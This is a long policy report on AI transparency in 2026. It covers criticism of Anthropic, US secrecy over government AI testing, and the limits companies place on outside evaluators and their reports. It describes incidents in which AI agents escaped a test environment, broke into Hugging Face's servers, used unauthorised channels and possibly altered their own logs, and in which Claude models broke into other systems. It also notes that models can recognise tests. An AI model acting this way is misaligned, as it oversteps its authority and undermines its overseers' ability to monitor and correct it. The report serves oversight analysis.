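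### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that suits it.

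According to *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), the center gave these examples: Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, in February had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November. They include safety researchers, Nobel laureates and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Some founded AI companies or promote open-source models, so they have interests of their own.

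A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that Anthropic wants "a race to the top on safety", in which it shows that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that others compete on safety too. The spokesperson added that Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". Amodei had made a longer defence in October, in a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces. He argued that this strategy works far better for a company at the frontier, and that in the past year Anthropic had done more to promote safety at its own expense than its critics acknowledged. His examples included support for California's SB 53, strong safeguards against biological misuse, and the delay of Mythos. He said the weaker pause commitments were necessary for flexibility.

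The statement doesn't accuse Anthropic of refusing outside review, and the company has the best information-sharing grade in the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute's chair and president signed the statement, as did David Krueger, one of the seven experts who graded the companies. Their signing is consistent with the index, in which the best of nine companies earned only a C+. The index also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges to pause. The statement singles out Anthropic because the organisers believe it is the only one that sells itself as a safety company.

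One item on Calvin's list does concern what Anthropic told outsiders. After Claude models broke into other people's systems, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that account, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. Legislators couldn't have corrected the account themselves, because most of the records of what the models had done belonged to Anthropic.

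Calvin also noted that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Such a pause keeps a model away from criminals, but it doesn't by itself stop the company from using that model to build the next one. Withholding a model therefore directly addresses misuse by the public. But if the main danger is AI that improves itself inside the company, as the statement's signatories fear, outsiders need to know how the company uses its unreleased models.

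## Government testing of AI: results kept secret for national security

Government testers can examine a model before its public release, and they don't work for the company that made it, so outsiders could use their reports to check the company's safety claims. In the United States, the main testers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says major developers have agreed to let CAISI evaluate models before release, mainly for the risk that they could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. The AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos Preview, does similar work for the British government and, like CAISI, depends on companies' cooperation.

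### What the testers published before June 2026

In December 2024 the two institutes (CAISI then had a different name) published a joint test of OpenAI's o1. The model solved 45% of 40 publicly available hacking challenges, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 35%. The published results showed roughly how much better o1 was at hacking and included very little that would help readers hack anything.

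CAISI also published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, in September 2025 and May 2026. In the first evaluation, when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

CAISI had no duty to publish any of this, so officials could stop publishing without breaking a rule. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

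### The June order and the halt to CAISI's reports

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

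The order also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing before release. A developer could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company, and help choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The order rules out mandatory licensing. It doesn't mention CAISI, and it classifies only the process for measuring cyber abilities.

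A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing the results within the government. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story.

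The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House gave the newspaper no reason, saying only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Officials may also have been competing over who would do the testing, since some thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Officials who wanted control of the testing and officials who feared leaks would both have had a reason to silence CAISI.

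Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the pause on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement and asked only that CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the DeepSeek evaluations had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. His press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), shows that he believed the pause was still in force. The order's 60 days ran out on 1 August. If officials meant the pause to last only until the new process was ready, they should have been able to end it then or explain why they needed longer.

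### The undisclosed framework

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the testing framework was complete but that the public would not see it. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", without giving any reason, protective or commercial, for withholding it.

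Some of the framework's contents reached the press through people the White House had briefed. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) collects these reports. The framework apparently covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) with advanced abilities that could threaten national security, though it defines neither standard clearly. During the 30-day review, the company would hold the model in a high-security environment, restrict its own employees' access and log every use. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model. On 4 August the White House briefed selected companies on the framework, while others remained uninformed.

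Developers have reason to treat the voluntary framework as more than voluntary, because a developer that declines to volunteer a model can't be sure that officials will leave its release alone. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the directive that led the company to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it didn't lift the restrictions until 30 June. Also in June, officials citing security concerns asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

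### The records dispute

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It also asked who was taking part and on what legal authority, but did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. On 1 September it sued four agencies to get a faster answer.

The government released 132 pages in mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, qualified his own headline with the words "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, the government declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It had found 30 relevant records, 60 pages in all, and withheld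 every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of them:

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; confidential advice within government |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Confidential advice within government |
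| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The government has a fairly good case for withholding the messages. A spy could use a list of organisations that hold an unreleased model to decide where to try to steal access. The government also says it drew the names from confidential customer lists, which is partly a commercial reason for secrecy. Some companies might not mind being named, since several of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing are publicly known, but the government could hardly assume all of them would agree.

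The government identified the draft order as the record covering the framework's legal authority. It is withholding the draft, citing the confidentiality of legal and policy advice, so national security doesn't explain why the public can't learn what law the framework rests on.

Withholding the framework is harder to explain. The national-security exemption applies only to classified information, and an official had reportedly said in August that the framework wasn't classified. The official may have been careless, only part of the document may be classified, or officials may have classified it later. The rules allow them to do so even after someone has requested a document, if a senior official takes part in the decision. The government says in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that no part of the 60 pages can be released separately. But the June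 order had already announced the 30-day limit and the selection of trusted partners. Seven pages on the same subject almost certainly repeat some of that, and releasing those lines would do no harm.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November. The government could use the mosaic argument here, but a judge could test it by privately reading the document, which is short.

### Models withheld from British testers

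In early September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) gives no reason but says the decision raised fears in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer of advanced AI. On the day of that report, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an outside group that had investigated cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. The company was evidently still willing to give some outsiders access, though investigating past incidents does not replace testing a new model.

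In the second episode, Politico reported on 24 September that Cairncross's office had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their new models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, launched two days earlier. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. But neither company had answered his questions, and the White House request doesn't prove that they complied, or that they would have refused the institute without it.

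American officials gave two reasons. One official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The official was claiming first access for the United States and cited no harm that this would prevent. The other reason was that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That would justify a short delay if the institute was likely to leak a model or use it against American systems, but officials don't appear to have suggested either. It is also a weak reason to keep testers away from a model after its launch, unless they were to receive a version with fewer safeguards.

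If the official was right that the policy covered every new frontier model, it may also have influenced Anthropic's refusal in early September. Nothing public confirms that it did, so this report treats the refusal as Anthropic's own decision, which the company hasn't explained.

The White House then changed its mind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that developers could again give the institute early access without defying the administration. Companies may now share models but don't have to. If Anthropic or OpenAI now withholds a model from the institute, the September request no longer explains the decision.

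### Which results the security case covers

The security case for secrecy is strongest for the detailed record of a cyber evaluation. That record may contain unfixed flaws in real software, working attack code, and the prompts that got a model to produce it, all of which an attacker could copy. Testers also have to hide their questions from developers, who could otherwise train a model on them and make its next score mean little.

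Few of the critics dispute this. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) accepts that evaluators should withhold anything that could help someone carry out an attack, but wants officials to publish relatively safe information, such as the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one. Officials could justify hiding the exact threshold, because a developer who knew it might train a model to score just below it, but that would not justify hiding which kinds of ability count or who decides. The White House has also briefed the companies with the most to gain from training models this way.

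Whether to keep summary scores secret is harder to decide. Attackers can use a high score to choose a model, but companies often advertise the same ability. Anthropic, for instance, had already promoted Mythos Preview's hacking ability when the British institute published its results. Publishing a score does more harm if it reveals an ability the developer hasn't announced, or a weakness in the safeguards of a model already on sale. Testers could withhold such a result until the developer fixed the problem.

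The pause on CAISI's reports seems to have been broader than national security requires. The order's classified process concerns cyber abilities, but CAISI also tests for biological and chemical risks. Publishing an overall rating of those risks is usually much less dangerous than publishing a laboratory protocol. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek dealt with models that anyone can download, so attackers could run the same tests themselves. Withholding results about those models mainly keeps information from businesses that are deciding whether to use them.

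Londoño also objects that outsiders don't know who the evaluators are, whether their assumptions are sound or whether they are competent. If the evaluators approve a model with a serious flaw, the public can't tell whether they missed it or deliberately ignored it. The developer of a safe model may suspect politics if they block it. Allen (2026) points out in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, that the administration has already retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that a classified threshold lets officials widen or narrow their reviews without telling anyone.

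Governments could safely release much of what outsiders need to check for favouritism, including the criteria, the list of models reviewed and a short reason for each decision. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the European Union publishes the legal powers under which its AI Office may demand access to models and evaluate them. Checking whether the evaluators are competent is harder, because it requires examining their questions and the model's answers, which there is the strongest reason to keep secret. Someone with a security clearance could still do it. Fear of informing attackers is a poor reason to keep the rules from Congress, yet Protect Democracy said in September that Congress hadn't seen them either.

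Outside evaluators also need some of this information for their own work. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy argues that people working to prevent a repeat can't tell whether the government's review tests for this kind of escape. Officials could say whether it does without giving attackers much help, though it would be embarrassing to admit that it doesn't.

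## What outside evaluators of AI companies are allowed to examine

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the attack on Hugging Face within weeks of it happening. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published a long report in August 2026. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and agreed with them beforehand on which questions the researchers would answer. A company can limit a review this way without refusing it, and people who hear only that it let outsiders in may assume the outsiders saw everything relevant.

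| Limit on the review | What reviewers can't tell |
|---|---|
| Dates | Whether the problem started earlier or went on afterwards |
| Questions | Whether something went wrong that they had no permission to look into |
| Models | How the company's other models behave |
| Time on site | Whether they found nothing because there was nothing to find or because they ran out of time |
| Staff interviews | What employees know but never wrote down |
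| Choice of evaluator | Whether a more critical reviewer would have reached a different conclusion |

Every review needs some limits, but they matter most when reviewers find nothing wrong. Suppose reviewers get one week of a model's records. If they find that it deceived users, that finding holds whatever happened in other weeks. If they find no deception, the model may still have deceived users in a week they couldn't see. A company could therefore get a clean report from honest reviewers by choosing what they can examine.

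Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this misses a lot. It says a model can do serious damage inside the company long before its release. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warning signs, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

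### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigators reached their agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. There were seven permitted questions about the agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves:

1. Which models took part in the attack, and did OpenAI use them internally, only test them or intend to release them?
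2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

A day earlier, METR had published its own outline of what an investigation like this should cover. The first six questions closely resemble ones in that outline, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three of METR's topics: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

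The seventh question, whether the test had helped cause the incident, was fair, and the answer is useful to anyone who designs tests. The investigators found that it had, partly because an estimated 30–40% of its target programs were impossible to break into in the required way. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might also explain some of what happened. But the investigators were not permitted to examine the role of training, so readers did not learn whether it had contributed.

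OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It said the period began when a model first gained administrator access to the internal software store that the agents later misused, and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The records supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. OpenAI had already said in a public talk that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators couldn't examine either of these, so they couldn't say whether the company had missed weeks of warning signs.

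The end date also weakened the evidence from inside the permitted period. OpenAI copied the agents' messages on 20 July, by which time agents had gained powers that might have let them edit or delete some of them. The investigators thought tampering was unlikely, but they couldn't rule it out because they had no records of what the agents did in that last week.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the investigators could not query it. They could only read transcripts of what each agent did and wrote, so they couldn't rerun the situation with one detail changed, which is the obvious way to find out why a model did something. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Safety was a good reason for this restriction, since the model had just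 helped to attack another company. An isolated machine might have made some supervised experiments safe, but setting one up during the investigation would have been difficult.

The time limit turned out to be the most flexible restriction. OpenAI first allowed two days on site, and the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that the company had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After they asked how it had chosen them, OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. They then pointed out that the collection was incomplete, and on a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler search. They estimated that the final set covered well over 95% of the agents' relevant messages. They also corrected mistakes, including their belief until the third visit that a recurring term in the messages meant a phase of a project, when it was an agent's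 name.

Six days was still far too short to read over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long. The investigators relied on AI agents to read them, and the agents made errors that took some time to notice. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved in the attack. The investigators acknowledged that it might have misled them, although they saw no case of this.

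The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for data and the company supplied it, attesting that the transcripts were unredacted. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found them forthcoming.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact anything else not already public. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, though the private version had over a hundred, and it removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. It cited intellectual property, a commercial reason, for both restrictions. The investigators stated that none of the redactions was important to their conclusions, apart from those they had marked.

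METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It isn't short of money, and says it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. But it still needs companies' goodwill, because it can't investigate a company that won't let it in. Few evaluators admit this as openly as METR, which disclosed that the investigators had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders after an incident, and that this had affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. The investigators stand by their conclusions.

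OpenAI twice gave the investigators more evidence when they pointed out gaps, and it let them publish a detailed account of an embarrassing failure, so on balance the investigation doesn't look like an attempt at evasion. But the excluded topics are the ones that would show whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack and whether it has since fixed the problem. OpenAI's own report on the incident drew partly on the investigators' work. They didn't see that report before it was published, and confirming its claims was outside their scope, so their involvement isn't an endorsement of it.

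### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators much broader access. Anthropic announced that it would bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside the company much as its own staff do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged "employee-like access" as well, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

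Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the main terms. OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms are the most detailed, and it described them in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) and on social media.

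| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six | Six, for four months |
| Systems | Company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, saved copies from training, training data and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks | Staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance; if others approach Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation |
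| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and model design | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

The rules on conversations with employees differ most. At Anthropic, an employee who thinks a safety test was badly run can mention it to a METR researcher over lunch. At OpenAI, if an employee without approval tries to tell Apollo the same thing, the company will hear about the approach before the conversation can go further, so some employees will keep quiet. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Checking is sensible because employees are sometimes wrong, but this rule lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of an accurate account. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined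 to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four outside assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She also complained that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on an approved list.

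Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can use a handful of models and ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide them and must approve each researcher. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, which will let readers see whether the refusals mostly concern one subject.

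One of the models Transluce is evaluating is for internal use only, and Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about internal models. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was also internal. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's full report. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving its testers, it could tell OpenAI and the committee, but not the public.

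METR's first assessment at OpenAI will look for misbehaviour in a single training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but says that it falls short of Altman's pledge. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, seems to him more like a contractor. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

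Anthropic's written terms are better for outsiders, but there is little evidence yet of how they work in practice. METR's study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research ran from 12 August to 29 October, far longer than the Hugging Face investigators had. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. But METR disclosed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, not just the narrow categories announced in October, and that Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. The study began two months before the announcement, so it may have followed older terms, in which case the new ones remain untested.

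### Apollo's complaint about its scope

Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI publicly disagreed about what Apollo was allowed to assess. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI was limiting the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

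The terms published in November describe a broader assessment, covering four claims: that training had not rewarded models for undermining their developers' control, that strong tests could not provoke models into doing so, that models had not attempted it during use inside the company, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. If Meinke is right, Apollo can say something about the first claim, for one part of one model's training, but almost nothing about the third, because training records don't show what models did once staff were using them.

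OpenAI could point out that it had promised access to "selected" models and training data. It had also divided the work into two stages, so it may regard the narrower scope as a first step. But the word "selected" commits the company to very little. If the agreement had named the models, the training stages and the dates, Apollo and OpenAI would have had less to argue about, and an outsider could have told who was right. The dispute suggests that Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits on its work has some value, because without it, readers of the eventual report might have assumed that Apollo had examined everything on the original list.

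### Which limits the security risks explain

Companies have good reason to worry about what evaluators do with sensitive information. METR (2026) disclosed two near-misses that show how leaks can happen. In one, a researcher put an AI-written app on a personal server, and a flaw in the app silently disabled the login check. An attacker found the server, took a key to public AI models and used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its tests normally use so much computing.

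The second incident came closer to exposing company secrets. METR had accidentally put some output from sensitive models into a database that outsiders could reach through a bug. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. Attackers had probed the same system, but METR found no sign that they had noticed the bug or read anything private. METR was reasonably careful by ordinary standards. In February, it had said that it tested and audited its security at least once a year (METR, 2026). It has since hired a security lead.

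Outside tests can also go wrong. In August the British AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had acted without authorisation during its own cyber tests. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reproduces a post about this by the journalist Eric Geller. He was most worried by an attempt to tamper with an open-source software package, but noted that the models were not configured as they would be in normal use. A company could reasonably insist on checking an outsider's test environment before handing over a model with its safeguards removed. But it can't assume that its own tests are safer, because the attack on Hugging Face started in one of OpenAI's own tests.

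These risks justify controls on where evaluators work and what they take away. A company can require them to use company laptops, stop them from copying files, run security checks on them and keep the group small. It can also keep a dangerous model under tight security, as OpenAI did.

The same risks do little to explain the choice of dates. A transcript from May is no easier to steal than one from July, and an investigator trusted with one can presumably be trusted with the other. OpenAI didn't claim otherwise, and tied the dates to a model's first administrator access and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those events explain why the investigators would concentrate on that period, but not why they couldn't look further back.

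There were security and commercial reasons to exclude some questions, but both apply more to publication than to access. A full account of OpenAI's safeguards could help an attacker while some of the holes are still open, which was a reason not to publish one in August but less of a reason to stop investigators from reading it in the office. Explaining how training produced the behaviour would also reveal methods that competitors want.

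A company has some security reason to limit access to Slack, since its internal messages include personal matters, legal advice and plans unrelated to safety. OpenAI could open only the channels used by the teams under assessment. The rule about unapproved employees is harder to defend, because an employee who wants to leak a secret can do so outside the office, whatever Apollo has agreed to. The rule mainly affects employees who want to raise a concern legitimately, and OpenAI could protect its secrets by having Apollo keep notes of those conversations on company machines.

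Companies usually limit evaluators' time on site because evaluators take up the attention of busy staff. OpenAI, for example, was still doing its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack when the outside evaluators arrived. This is not really a protective or commercial reason, and a company can deal with it by letting evaluators come back, as OpenAI did.

### What the law and the White House Accord require

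American law doesn't yet require AI companies to allow outside audits. California's SB 53 makes large developers disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to involve any. Illinois passed a stricter law in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California's legislature has also been considering SB 813, a bill on independent organisations that would verify AI companies' safety (CSIS, *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*).

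In September, the six companies that are due to hire auditors by 31 December signed the White House Accord, which is voluntary. Anthropic describes the relevant pledge as a promise to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". Under that wording, a company could keep its promise by hiring an evaluator to study one narrow topic. OpenAI has presented its November programme as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but thinks the programme breaks Altman's earlier pledge. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The first auditors may therefore have to agree their scope before those standards exist.

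Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Federal bank examiners have a legal right to examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. METR's researchers work under an agreement with Anthropic. They can report that someone at the company declined to answer a question, but they can't compel an answer.

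## What outside evaluators of AI companies are allowed to publish

A company that gives outside evaluators access can still limit what they publish. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers had to judge this alarming conclusion mostly from less informative evidence.

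Companies redact both their own safety reports and the reports that outside evaluators write. An evaluator who has read the full version of a company's report can say publicly whether the redactions seem fair. Redactions to the evaluator's own report are harder to discuss, because clearly describing a missing passage may reveal what it said.

### From private report to public version

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, shows how evaluators and companies can negotiate what is published. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the leading companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then decided which of its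 non-public information METR could disclose. METR could object if it thought a company was removing too much. It wrote the public report from what remained and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, to give notice rather than seek approval, though it made some minor edits in response.

METR considers this an improvement, because earlier agreements had required it to submit some of its reports for approval. But companies still have that power in some cases. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the three METR researchers made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions. They had started work before Anthropic announced broader access for evaluators in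 October, and they expected different terms in future. Even an unused veto can affect a review, since an evaluator may soften a sentence to keep the company from blocking the whole thing.

METR puts a short redaction summary statement at the top of documents like these. For the November assessment, it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. If METR writes that nothing important is missing, readers can treat the published evidence as nearly the whole case. Thin published evidence isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness if METR writes that its conclusions rest on redacted evidence. But readers may not learn from the statement how much the company removed, and they depend on METR's judgement of what was important.

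### METR's four criteria

When METR reviews a company's own report, it judges the redactions by four criteria:

1. Scope: what kind of information did the company remove, and how much?
2. Justification: does METR agree with the reasons the company has given publicly?
3. Balance: do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
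4. Materiality: do any of the redactions bear on a substantive disagreement between METR and the company?

METR first used these criteria in October 2025, when Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on planned redactions to that year's sabotage report. METR wrote that it "was asked" to apply them, so Anthropic may have helped choose the standard for its own redactions. The criteria are still sensible. An evaluator who checks only the justification could approve a long redaction that protects one real trade secret but also hides ten harmless facts, and the balance test should prevent that.

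The materiality criterion covers only redactions that bear on a disagreement between METR and the company. If a redacted passage convinced METR that a model was safe, the two would agree and the criterion would not apply, even though a reader who doubts the model's safety would most want to see that passage. In practice METR has read the criterion more broadly. In 2025 it named the redactions that were material to its assessment of the company's claims, including claims it accepted.

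### The five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

METR applied the same criteria in March 2026 to Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic had removed five passages and marked each with a footnote. It labelled four "intellectual property protection" and one "public safety reasons".

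METR, which had read all five passages, accepted the labels with two corrections. One of the four passages labelled as intellectual property contained no intellectual property, although METR agreed that it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought the public-safety label should have mentioned operational security. Four of the reasons are still commercial and one is protective, but only someone who had read the passages could have made these corrections.

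On balance, METR thought that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside. The redacted text had not greatly influenced METR's conclusions. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it criticised much of the reasoning in the report. Readers could follow most of those criticisms without the redacted passages.

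Five redactions are far too few to show how AI companies usually behave. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of redactions made for commercial reasons could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. But they all come from one report by a company that had chosen to invite a reviewer. Counting redactions also doesn't show how much text each one removed.

METR's approval of all five redactions is also hard to interpret. Europe's drug regulator rejected about three-quarters of the commercial redactions that companies proposed in its first year of publishing trial reports. Anthropic may have asked for less than the drug companies did. But the regulator could refuse a redaction, whereas METR could only criticise one, and METR needed Anthropic's cooperation for its next review.

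### Evidence that never reached the page

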